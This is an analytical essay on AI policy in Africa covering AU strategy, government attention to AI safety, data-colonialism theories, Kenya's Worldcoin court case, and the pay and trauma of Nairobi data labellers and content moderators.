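In April 2025 the AU announced that a five-year implementation plan was helping member states to build AI into their national development plans, according to Future Media News (2025). A year later, the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) still listed two of the main tools for checking progress, an African AI readiness index and the 2027 review, as planned. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in November that ministers had a draft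 before them, and *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported later that month that officials and development partners had reviewed Gabon's draft. The AU meant the first phase to produce strategies like these, but these drafts are little indication of whether the 2028 projects will have money and staff.

Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, found the same gap between plans and means across 99 AU policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. Early texts were exuberant. One called AI the "last invention of humanity", and another, from 2017, promised "maximum value creation" from robotics and artificial general intelligence. By 2024 the AU was writing about specific sectors and institutions, while reporting that about 590 million Africans had no electricity. Turobov argues that the AU treats missing infrastructure as a reason to make ambitious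 plans, because a plan can attract money and political will. He also warns that policy could drift away from what institutions can enforce or pay for.

### The exception for weapons

The AU wants binding international law on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Turobov contrasts this position with more hesitant ones elsewhere. In 2024 the AU noted that armed groups had easily acquired such weapons, and that the Somali militant group al-Shabaab was using drones to watch AU troops.

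Tombe and Kilungu cite an attack in Libya in 2020 as one of the first documented uses of a lethal autonomous weapon in Africa. Semi-autonomous drones are more common. Ethiopia used Turkish ones against rebels in Tigray, Mali used them against separatists in Kidal, and both sides in Sudan's civil war now use drones against each other and civilians. Yet Tombe and Kilungu say African policymakers mostly discuss autonomous weapons behind closed doors, and they want the AU to join the UN talks on regulating these weapons.

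The AU has also taken a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. The strategy cites this position through a communiqué from the AU's Peace and Security Council, which handles conflicts. In it, the AU calls cyberattacks a growing threat to peace and insists on respect for state sovereignty. The AU thus accepts strict international rules where a danger has already reached the continent. Its silence on extinction probably has more to do with how distant that risk seems than with a general dislike of regulation.

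### Thirty-five speeches and thirteen national strategies

The AU's priorities might differ from those of its members. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared the two in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the AU issued from 2023 to 2026. They also read the continental strategy, and national strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries (twelve, according to their introduction).

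They divide AI safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety covers near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" safety covers the longer-term dangers of power concentrated in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. This second kind would include extinction, but also a lasting monopoly, even if it killed nobody. The AU uses "structural" differently, as a heading for risks that include job losses and gender gaps.

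Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full and rated it by hand. They judged each strategy's overall tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the speeches into three postures. Development Champions present AI mainly as a source of growth, Governance Advocates stress ethics and regulation, and Strategic Balancers combine high ambitions for development with a substantive discussion of risk.

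| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
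| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not studied | Not studied |
| Uganda | Not studied | Low | Development Champion |

Every strategy received the top rating for its emphasis on development, and so did every government's speeches except Morocco's, which were rated medium. Rich and poor countries hardly differed. Nigeria ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub, and Benin and Mauritania, which have far less digital capacity, express similar hopes.

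Attention to safety varied much more. Six of the thirteen national strategies received low ratings for it. Four governments paid less attention to risk in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa paid more. The drop was largest for Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Nigeria rejected "paranoia" at the UN, but its strategy, which includes a formal framework for assessing risks, is one of the two rated highest. When governments address investors or diplomats, they evidently say less about danger than they do in their official plans.

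Where governments did discuss safety, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to structural risks, but they overstate this when they conclude that existing policies seem not to address these risks at all. They report that Kenya's strategy names data colonialism and the power of digital platforms as governance problems, and the AU warns of foreign technology, election manipulation and surveillance. These issues all concern who holds power. Their finding is more convincing for advanced systems that escape human control, which the AU addresses only in its one recommendation about existential risks.

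### How much the ratings can show

The collection is small, with about three speeches or statements per government. Iluobe and Selvan included only occasions where AI was the central subject, and they left out some material because of language and translation problems. They read the documents by hand because there were too few for computer-based text analysis, and these varied too much in length, type and language. That was a reasonable choice, but they report no second set of ratings from an independent reader, so a difference between "medium" and "medium-high" may reflect one reader's judgement. In the text, they also group Ethiopia with countries that focus heavily on adoption, although they rate its strategy medium-high for safety.

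The ratings describe what governments present in public. They do not measure budgets, enforcement or the work of security agencies, and official strategies tend to promise more than ministries can deliver. The sample also does not represent the whole continent. Iluobe and Selvan believe they studied Africa's most engaged governments and that most of the others have no AI strategy.

Iluobe and Selvan also did not score strategies from other regions. They acknowledge that Africa is not alone in putting adoption before governance, but without those scores, readers cannot tell whether African governments neglect structural risk more than others do. The two researchers thank participants at a conference of the effective altruism movement, where AI's long-term dangers are a major concern, and they argue openly that governments should give structural risk more attention. Ratings by someone who doubts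 that view would be a useful check, though holding it does not make their ratings wrong.

### A sensible order, or a gap that leaves countries exposed

The pattern may reflect sound priorities. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks ordinary electricity. A government short of nurses, teachers and power stations can reasonably give an uncertain danger lower priority and treat AI safety as a luxury until it has met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan add a practical reason to focus on near-term harms, which have identifiable victims and fit laws that governments already know how to write. Dangers such as concentrated power are more diffuse and harder to write specific rules for.

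Iluobe and Selvan consider this explanation incomplete. They argue that AI's most important risks for Africa are not distant, because disinformation, misused surveillance and job losses are already present and dependence on foreign technology is growing. They also argue that the choice between safety and opportunity is partly artificial, since large technology companies influence which problems governments take up. The first objection is a reason to criticize the six strategies that rated low, but it doesn't give ministers a reason to worry about loss of control, because the harms it names are mostly near-term. The second relies on general research about technology companies' influence on policy, and Iluobe and Selvan did not test whether companies had shaped the African documents they read.

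Iluobe and Selvan's argument about timing is stronger. Standards, infrastructure and contracts are hard to undo, and a small group of governments is settling the rules for advanced AI now. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Research they cite indicates that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, state capacity and languages differ. A government that waits until it is richer may end up depending on both foreign rules and foreign models.

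Limited resources are a stronger reason for African governments not to test frontier models than for them not to take a position on those models. Testing is expensive and uses money that could fund clinics, while agreeing a common position before a UN meeting takes some diplomats and a few days. The AU's strategy commits it to agreeing such positions, and *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents the strategy as an example of how African states can coordinate before negotiations reach their final stages. Kenya and South Africa, both classed as Governance Advocates in the study, have since signed a call for control of frontier AI, which shows that governments with urgent needs at home can still take a position on the most powerful systems.

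## The case that AI extracts data and repeats colonial patterns

Kenya's national AI strategy names data colonialism as a governance problem, and the African Union warns of foreign technology that undermines national sovereignty. Scholars made both complaints before governments began holding AI summits. *Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) argues that companies appropriate human life by turning it into data. *Digital colonialism* (Kwet, 2019) uses South Africa as a case study of American companies' control over other countries' technology. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) examines the algorithms that African countries import, and *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) looks for colonial hierarchies in how people build, test and govern AI. The papers differ on what outsiders take, who takes it and what makes the taking colonial as well as commercial.

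| Theory | What outsiders take | Who takes it | How they take it | Why the theorists call it colonial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data colonialism | Human life, in the form of data | Companies and governments, chiefly in the West and China | Platforms and devices that record behaviour for profit | A few claim a right to the world's resources, as settlers claimed land |
| Digital colonialism | Rent, data and control | US technology companies, with support from the US state | Ownership of software, hardware and networks | Whole countries become dependent on a foreign power |
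| Algorithmic colonization | Behavioural data and the authority to define African problems | Western technology monopolies | Imported algorithms, sold as solutions to social problems | Outsiders dominate a society through its infrastructure and call it help |
| Decolonial AI | Labour, legal protection and a say in the rules | Companies, governments and standard-setting bodies | Biased decisions, risky testing and exclusion from rule-making | Hierarchies from the colonial period persist |

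### Data colonialism and digital colonialism

Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, cite historians who place slavery, plantations and seized land at the centre of industrial growth in Europe and North America. They reason that a new seizure of resources on that scale could lay the foundations of a new economic order. The resource now being seized, in their account, is daily life, which companies record and turn into data for profit.

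Other scholars had introduced the term "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. They accept that physical violence plays a smaller part in data colonialism than it did in historical colonialism. In their view, both involve a belief that a few people are entitled to everyone's resources in the name of progress and reason.

Couldry and Mejias illustrate this with the *Requerimiento*, a text that Spanish conquerors read aloud to indigenous Americans in a language they did not understand. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias compare it to clicking "accept" under terms and conditions that hardly anyone can follow. The historian Quinn Slobodian, who criticises their theory in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, notes that the example appears in two of their books.

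Couldry and Mejias say data colonialism can happen anywhere, so their theory applies to a teenager in Manchester as well as one in Mombasa. They describe China and the West as its two poles and say its effects are worse where it overlaps with the legacy of older empires. Their argument therefore gives Southern governments a reason to object to how technology companies behave, but a weaker reason to claim that the South is in a special position.

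Kwet makes the stronger claim about the South. In a later essay, also called *Digital colonialism*, Kwet defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another country politically, economically and socially. Colonial powers built railways and ports to carry raw materials out, and American companies now own much of the software, hardware and network capacity that other countries depend on. Southern countries supply minerals, data and cheap labour, including data labelling, and buy back finished services.

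Cloud computing increases this dependence. Free software licences let anyone study and change a program, so a government could in principle escape a foreign supplier. But when the program runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers, the user can no longer control it, whatever the licence permits. The supplier also receives data it can use to improve the service, which attracts more users and therefore more data.

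Kwet's main example is South African schools. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. It also proposed that the national department collect data on pupils "for the lifecycle of the user", so officials could study the link between schooling and later employment. Children who learn on one company's software may prefer it as adults, and some of them will become the country's programmers.

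China complicates this account. Kwet replies that, among the world's largest listed companies, American firms earn 76% of profits in software and services and Chinese firms earn 10%. These figures predate the current AI race, and Kwet concedes that Chinese companies hold large foreign market shares in 5G networks, surveillance cameras and social media. Couldry and Mejias object that Kwet says little about Chinese technology companies in Africa, where a ministry that buys a Chinese network may become just as dependent. They also think Kwet's evidence could be described as worldwide corporate surveillance in countries with a colonial past, rather than a new kind of colonialism.

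### Imported solutions and surviving hierarchies

Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, wrote about what happens when African countries adopt systems built on Western assumptions. In 2016 Facebook announced that it would map the population of most of Africa using satellite images, population data and computer vision. Birhane argues that the company gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge about the continent's people and justified this as humanitarian aid.

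Financial technology firms in Africa collect borrowers' browsing history, location and spending on phone credit, and use them to decide who deserves a loan. Birhane acknowledges that Africans as well as outsiders run the continent's start-ups, so Western monopolies cannot be responsible for all of this. The local and foreign firms share a business model that treats people as raw material.

Imports can also crowd out local products. Birhane quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local developers to write add-ons. Even a tool that works well elsewhere may not suit its new setting. An accurate imported system for reading mammograms, for example, could be the wrong purchase in Sub-Saharan Africa. Mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries, but research that Birhane cites found them less suitable in the region, where patients are younger,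 arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available.

Birhane argues that companies lead the colonialism she sees in AI, whereas governments led traditional colonialism, though she admits that the line between companies and governments is blurred. She does not reject AI in general, or even Western AI, and she praises a model that the Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team built to diagnose disease in cassava plants.

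Mohamed and colleagues use the older concept of "coloniality", meaning the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule ends. This lets them discuss colonial effects without claiming that anyone is founding a new empire. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they wrote partly for people who build AI.

"Decolonial AI" looks for colonial patterns in three kinds of harm. "Algorithmic oppression" is automated decision-making that extends existing discrimination. "Algorithmic exploitation" includes badly paid data labelling and testing unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection. "Algorithmic dispossession" means policies that concentrate power and assets among a minority. One example is the 2019 declaration on data flows at the G20 summit in Osaka, which India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign because they felt it did not represent their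 interests.

The dates support only part of their best-known case of exploitation. They say that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weak there, and intended to use them later in the United States and Britain. The dates fit Nigeria, but Kenya voted nine months after the 2016 American presidential election, so its election cannot have been a test for that one. The concern that companies seek out places with weak laws does not depend on the Kenyan example.

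As a remedy, they want developers to question their own assumptions as they work, rather than adding an ethics review at the end, and to learn from the communities that will live with the results. Couldry and Mejias see this as a programme for making AI fairer and more accountable, which leaves the wider data economy largely alone.

### Iris scans in Kenya

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin, which gives people a digital identity to prove that they are human. People enrol by looking into the Orb, a device that scans the iris and face. In Kenya, they received cryptocurrency tokens in return, worth about 7,000 shillings or $50 according to the organisations that later sued. Techpoint Africa reported that more than 300,000 Kenyans were scanned.

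The companies involved included two Tools for Humanity companies, one in the United States and one in Germany, along with the Worldcoin Foundation in the Cayman Islands and World Assets in the British Virgin Islands. A Kenyan firm, Platinum De Plus, acted as a local agent.

Kenya passed a Data Protection Act in 2019, and its data regulator discovered the scanning in March 2022, according to the judgment in Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). In June the regulator told the companies to restrict their data processing until 60 days had passed or they had shown a lawful basis for it. In September their lawyers replied by email that the companies would proceed. The 60 days had passed, but the judge still called the reply "utter defiance" and noted that the companies had disregarded repeated directions.

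The regulator warned the public on 28 July 2023, during a new enrolment drive. In August the High Court, acting on the regulator's complaint, stopped the processing of new biometric data until it could hear the case (JURIST, *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns*, 2023). On 5 September the regulator cancelled the companies' registration certificates. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, and four other organisations had meanwhile brought a separate case.

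The companies argued that they had submitted a privacy risk assessment, that people took part voluntarily and knew what they were agreeing to, and that the Orb did not need approval as a communications device. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected these defences on 5 May 2025. She found that the companies had started collecting data without valid registration or a proper risk assessment, had used the Orb without approval, and had sent data abroad without showing they met the legal conditions for doing so.

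Aburili also found that people had not given valid consent, because the companies had explained too little and agents had sometimes installed the app and accepted its terms for them. She described the tokens as a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". On this reasoning, a payment that might hardly tempt a rich person can make a poor person's agreement less voluntary.

The court gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the regulator's supervision. It barred them from collecting more without an adequate risk assessment or by using tokens to induce consent, so they could return if they met the legal conditions. It did not order compensation for the people they had scanned, and it declined to make the government issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data.

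The regulator later said the company had erased all the iris scans from the 2023 enrolment, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion, and its director, Nora Mbagathi, said companies treat people, especially in Africa, as "an extractable data source". The business continued elsewhere. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reported new funding in July 2026, and in October the project launched identity tools for banks and AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

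The case supports parts of several theories. The consent was largely meaningless, as Couldry and Mejias would expect, and the people who bore the risk were poor, as Mohamed and colleagues would expect. But the court needed only the constitution and ordinary data protection law to decide the case. The state could also suspend a foreign company and have its data destroyed, which no colony could do, although more than three years passed between the regulator's discovery and the judgment.

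Kenya's government has collected biometric data too. In an earlier case, again with the Katiba Institute as a party, the High Court found that the state had unlawfully skipped a risk assessment before rolling out its Huduma identity cards. According to Diarra (2026), in *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, a court halted the successor to Huduma, Maisha Namba, from 2023 until August 2024, and the scheme had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026. Citizens may want protection from their own government as well as from foreign companies.

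### Sovereignty, licences and local models

Data sovereignty means control over who owns, uses and stores data. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) argues that Southern countries need it to benefit from AI. Non-African telecoms companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres, and sensitive records about African populations often sit on servers abroad. Png also reports that large technology companies' free use of national data holds back local data businesses.

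Governments can pursue sovereignty more or less strictly. Kenya allows personal data to leave the country if the destination protects it adequately, and the Worldcoin judgment showed that a court will enforce this condition. According to Slobodian, Brazil has gone further and is promoting data localisation (keeping data inside the country) and the construction of domestic data centres.

Owning the infrastructure is harder than passing a law. *The next bottleneck for African digital identity is infrastructure, not software* (Singal, 2026) reports that private investors are taking a larger role in the physical infrastructure that "sovereign" identity systems will eventually depend on. A ministry could set the rules for its citizens' data while renting the servers from an owner with other priorities.

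Sovereignty can also belong to a people within a state. Png points to the Indigenous data sovereignty movement, which claims collective rights over data about Indigenous communities and lands, and notes that these claims challenge governments as well as companies. Community licences would apply a similar idea to language data. Speakers who record and transcribe their language could let local schools use the collection freely but require a foreign company to pay or to share the model it trained. An ordinary open licence would give the schools and the company the same terms.

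Enforcing such a licence would be difficult. In Kenya the Orb operators worked in public, and stopping them still took a regulator and five organisations. Speakers of a small language would first have to prove that a company had used their recordings to train a model.

Locally built models could reduce both the mismatch and the dependence that Birhane describes. The cassava model did so for a narrow task. Morocco's dialect tools from Mistral help mainly with the mismatch, because Mistral, a French company, still owns the model. Kwet's argument about cloud computing suggests that a country should also be able to run the model on machines it controls.

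### The roles that Png gives Southern actors

Png focuses mainly on who governs AI. Organisers can invite Southern delegates to every meeting without changing who gets the money and makes the decisions, which Png calls the "paradox of participation". To avoid this, Png proposes three formal roles for Southern governments, companies, scholars and civil society groups.

In the first role, they would challenge rules and institutions that exclude people, including through litigation. Png cites a case that the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission brought against Kenya's national identity system. The same commission was one of the five organisations that sued over Worldcoin, which led to the destruction of the data.

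Southern actors would also define what counts as harm. According to Png, Northern discussion covers dangers from "runaway AI" to biased algorithms but neglects mineral supply chains, outsourced labour and the ownership of infrastructure. Png wants these added but does not ask for runaway AI to be dropped. A foreign auditor could also easily miss risks rooted in local history. Some South Africans, for example, associate the government's Smart ID card with the population register that the apartheid state used to segregate them.

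The third role is to supply other ways of governing AI. People affected by a system could share decisions with officials inside existing institutions, Southern countries could cooperate outside those institutions, and activists could build alternatives. The 2025 Kigali summit, which produced a common African declaration, is an example of cooperation between Southern countries.

Png warns that governments and citizens often have different aims, as the Kenyan identity cases show. Giving a ministry more influence at the UN therefore does not necessarily give citizens more control over their data.

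### Colonialism without conquest

According to Couldry and Mejias, the communication scholars Segura and Waisbord argue that data collection cannot be colonial without the brutal violence of colonial rule. They prefer the term "data extractivism", which describes the exploitation without the comparison to colonialism. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial powers also moved from physical force to other methods, such as law and the "scientific" collection of data. They see colonialism as a claim to the world's resources, and conquest as only one way of enforcing it.

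This reply saves the theory by widening the definition of "colonial". If the word covers any vast, self-justifying appropriation, it no longer distinguishes Kenya's position from Norway's, which is a distinction Southern critics usually want to make. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem because their concept refers to specific inequalities that outlasted colonial rule, and researchers can look for those in a particular case.

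Slobodian disputes the historical comparison with empire. Colonised people could hardly miss their subordination, but most people never see companies harvesting their data. Empires also seldom ruled by domination alone. They relied on local intermediaries and offered goods that people wanted, in a very unequal exchange. Slobodian concludes that the word "empire" may mobilise people against injustice but adds little to the analysis of corporate power.

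Yet a more accurate history of colonialism may improve the comparison. Platinum De Plus, the Kenyan agent, was the kind of intermediary that Slobodian describes, and people got something they wanted in exchange for their scans. A theory that included local partners would also explain the start-ups in Birhane's account and why some Southern officials welcome the companies that others want to keep out.

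### What one person's data is worth

A single person's record is usually worth little by itself, because a model learns from patterns across very many people. Kwet likewise explains that a system needs millions of pictures to recognise a letter in all its forms. The low value of each record weakens the charge of plunder, which suggests that each person has lost something valuable. If Worldcoin gave each of 300,000 Kenyans $50 in tokens, it spent about $15 million, and it is far from obvious that any one scan was worth more than $50 to the company.

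The theorists can accept this, because they object to appropriation on a vast scale. If the value lies in the combined data, paying people one by one will never give them much of it, and a group has a better claim than any of its members. That favours community licences over individual payments. Market price is also a poor measure of harm, because people cannot change their irises if their scans leak.

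### Who pays for localisation

Localisation rules could burden the firms that governments hope to help. A start-up in Nairobi that rents computing power from an American cloud company might have to buy it in Kenya instead, where supply is scarce because Africa has few data centres. A global company could spread the cost of a local data centre over many customers, or leave the market.

Supporters of sovereignty can answer that local firms already pay for their dependence. Research that Png cites found that more than twice as many countries in the South as in the North have no local connection point to the big American platforms' networks. Internet providers in those countries pay more to reach the same content. This shows that dependence is expensive, but not that localisation would cost less. Kenya's conditional rule looks like the safer choice for a small economy, because it lets firms keep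 using foreign suppliers that protect the data.

Localisation also has a political drawback. China's restrictions helped companies such as Baidu and Alibaba grow, but Slobodian points out that they also limited political freedom. When a government forces all data onto domestic servers, its own police can reach that data more easily.

### Whether the theory underrates users

The digital anthropologist Payal Arora argues that theories of this kind give Southern users too little credit for their own choices. In 2017 the sociologist Antonio Casilli similarly complained that loose talk of colonialism treats formerly colonised countries as victims without agency. Slobodian adds that phones give people real pleasure, access to other people's creativity and relief from tedious errands. He suggests that critics who treat these benefits as a trick have no answer if people do not want to be liberated.

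Birhane would agree that people are not passive, and blames technology companies for treating them as if they were. Couldry and Mejias say that resistance always depends on local conditions, but their phrase "myth of convenience" comes close to telling users they are mistaken about their own interests. Arora's work can also support the decolonial side. Png cites Arora's finding that ideas about privacy draw disproportionately on evidence from white, middle-class people in the West to argue for rules that reflect what people elsewhere value.

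Slobodian also argues that many users profit from the companies that harvest their data, because their pensions hold technology shares. He limits this claim to the Global North. More than half of Americans own such shares, either directly or through funds. Most Kenyans who looked into the Orb probably had no such stake, so the difference between North and South looks larger if he is right.

People's choices depend on what they know and what they can afford to refuse. Someone who needs $50 may reasonably accept it for a scan, and a court that forbids the deal removes that option without replacing the money. But when agents accepted the terms on users' behalf, the users made no choice, so respect for their choices cannot justify what the agents did. The five organisations that sued were not among the people scanned. Asking those who took the tokens whether they would do it again, with the terms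 properly explained, would test Arora's objection better than further argument about empire.

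## The people who label data and moderate content for AI companies

Kwet writes that Southern countries supply American technology companies with cheap labour, including data labelling, among other things. AI companies need this data work because models trained on the internet pick up the abuse in it. The best-documented cases are in Nairobi, where people have done the work for about the legal minimum wage of a receptionist. Former moderators there have spent more than four years trying to hold Meta, the owner of Facebook, responsible for damage to their health.

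### From the AI company to the worker

OpenAI's GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. It had learned from hundreds of billions of words, too many for people to check by hand. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the solution, which social media companies had already tried. People label examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, and a separate AI system learns from the labels to recognise such text. The developer can then use this system to block toxic answers before users see them and to remove such text from the training data of later models.

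Other data workers outline objects in pictures or compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. Content moderators make similar judgements about social media posts.

AI companies often hire data labelers and content moderators through other companies. Some contract with an outsourcing firm, which recruits and manages staff in a city such as Nairobi, Manila or Accra. Others use an online platform that pays self-employed people for each small task. Unlike outsourced workers, platform workers may have no employer to complain to. In both arrangements, the client pays an intermediary, and workers seldom know how much. In an interview quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a worker named Paul, who assumed there was a big budget behind his tasks, told the Washington Post, "None of that is trickling down to us."

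OpenAI's arrangement with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi, shows who decided what.

| Decision | OpenAI | Sama | What workers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour | Set salaries and bonuses | Take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour |
| Quotas | Says it set none | Says it asked for 70 passages a shift | 150 to 250 passages a shift |
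| Disturbing material | Chose the text and sent it | Accepted the work and assigned it | Graphic passages all week |
| Counselling | Left it to Sama | Says therapists were available at any time | Rare and unhelpful sessions |

The rate OpenAI agreed to pay Sama limited what Sama could pay its workers, although OpenAI did not set their salaries. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit text, which suggests it relied on Sama's word for the most important working conditions.

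### Labelling toxic text for ChatGPT

OpenAI began sending text to Kenya in November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT. It had signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one for each subject. Perrigo read payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously. This evidence is strong on pay but much weaker on how the whole group fared.

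Sama's figure of 70 passages in a nine-hour shift allows nearly eight minutes for each, while the other account's figure of 250 allows about two. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. The work also required judgement. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the documents contain no reply.

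In February 2022, Sama started a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. According to Sama, OpenAI added instructions about illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI replied that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

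Four employees said that managers gave them a different reason. On 14 February, TIME published an investigation of conditions among Sama's Facebook moderators, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Most of the labellers moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they did not want to expose staff to such content again, the staff answered that "it was a way to provide for our families".

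### How the pay compares

That answer supports the usual defence of outsourcing, that the work pays better than what people could otherwise find. Sama built its reputation on this defence, calling itself an "ethical AI" company and claiming to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Its late founder, Leila Janah, said that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

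Perrigo's figures allow a comparison with one local benchmark. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but it sets minimums for particular jobs.

| Pay or benchmark, 2021–22 | US dollars an hour |
|---|---|
| Junior labellers on the OpenAI project, after tax | 1.32 to 1.44 |
| Quality analysts on the project, after tax | Up to 2.00 |
| Sama's own range for the project, after tax | 1.46 to 3.74 |
| Sama's Facebook moderators, lowest figure | 1.50 |
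| Legal minimum for a Nairobi receptionist | 1.52 |
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | 12.50 |

The bottom of even Sama's own range is below the receptionist's minimum. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the labellers' pay is after tax and a legal minimum normally applies before tax. But junior labellers reached this level only with a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, on top of a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170). The bonus made up nearly 30% of the total. Without it, a labeller working 20 nine-hour shifts a month would have earned less than a dollar an hour.

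The legal minimum wage is a low standard, and in Kenya it does not reach most workers, who have informal jobs. Many of them probably earned less than the labellers, so the defence is likely to hold if the labellers' pay is compared with the median worker's earnings. A living wage is a harder test because it depends on what a family needs for food, rent and school fees. Where the typical worker is poor, a job can pay more than the median and still less than a living wage.

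The comparison also depends on whom Sama hired. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, interviewed a moderator, referred to as Wabe, who had taught science to university students in his home country. Informal work in Nairobi is a poor guide to what someone with that education could earn. Pay also varied within Sama. Some Facebook moderators told the Associated Press they had earned 60,000 shillings, or $414, a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That is nearly three times the junior labellers' basic salary, so the defence fits these moderators better.

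Sama also claimed that its workers' incomes had quadrupled after four years, though it wanted them to move on within two. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, asks whether they did. If so, a good part of the rise came from later employers. Young people's earnings also tend to grow in their first years of work, so Sama's contribution is hard to judge without a comparison group of similar people it did not hire.

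Janah's worry about distortion is reasonable for a whole industry, since hospitals could lose nurses if labelling paid several times as much, but it carries little weight for three dozen people. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, and doubling a junior labeller's take-home pay for all of them would have cost about $21,000 before tax. The $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checks, so the gap between that rate and the labellers' pay was not necessarily mostly profit. But OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion by early 2023 and could have afforded a higher rate.

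### Injuries that higher pay would not prevent

Better pay would not have changed the content. One of the OpenAI labellers had recurring visions after reading a single passage, and all four whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. They had a right to counselling, but said they rarely got it because of pressure to be productive. Two said they could only attend group sessions, which Sama denied. Facebook's moderators read about killings and abuse and also watched videos of them. Wabe saw the faces of friends within a few weeks of starting.

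More than 140 workers were reportedly diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Serrari Group. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that 140 former moderators had severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety. People who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit, so this does not show how common the disorder is among moderators. It is still a large number for an operation that employed about 200 moderators when it closed, although more people had worked there over the years.

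Safer work would mean a clear warning before workers sign a contract, a cap on hours with graphic material, a right to refuse it, and counselling time that doesn't count against productivity targets. These measures don't require a higher hourly wage, but they all cost money, so a contractor bidding on price has little reason to volunteer them. Sama's $70 bonus instead rewarded labellers for exposure to graphic material, so anyone who needed the money had to keep reading it.

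### The Kenyan court cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi in May 2022. He alleges forced labour and human trafficking, arguing that misleading job advertisements did not warn applicants what they would see. If that is true, it weakens the claim that people freely chose the work. He also alleges irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health care. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

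For more than two years the parties argued mainly over whether a Kenyan court could try Meta. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* traces the dispute. Meta said it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland and did not do business in Kenya. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri kept the company in the case, partly because it offers its services to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. Meta lost its appeal in September 2024.

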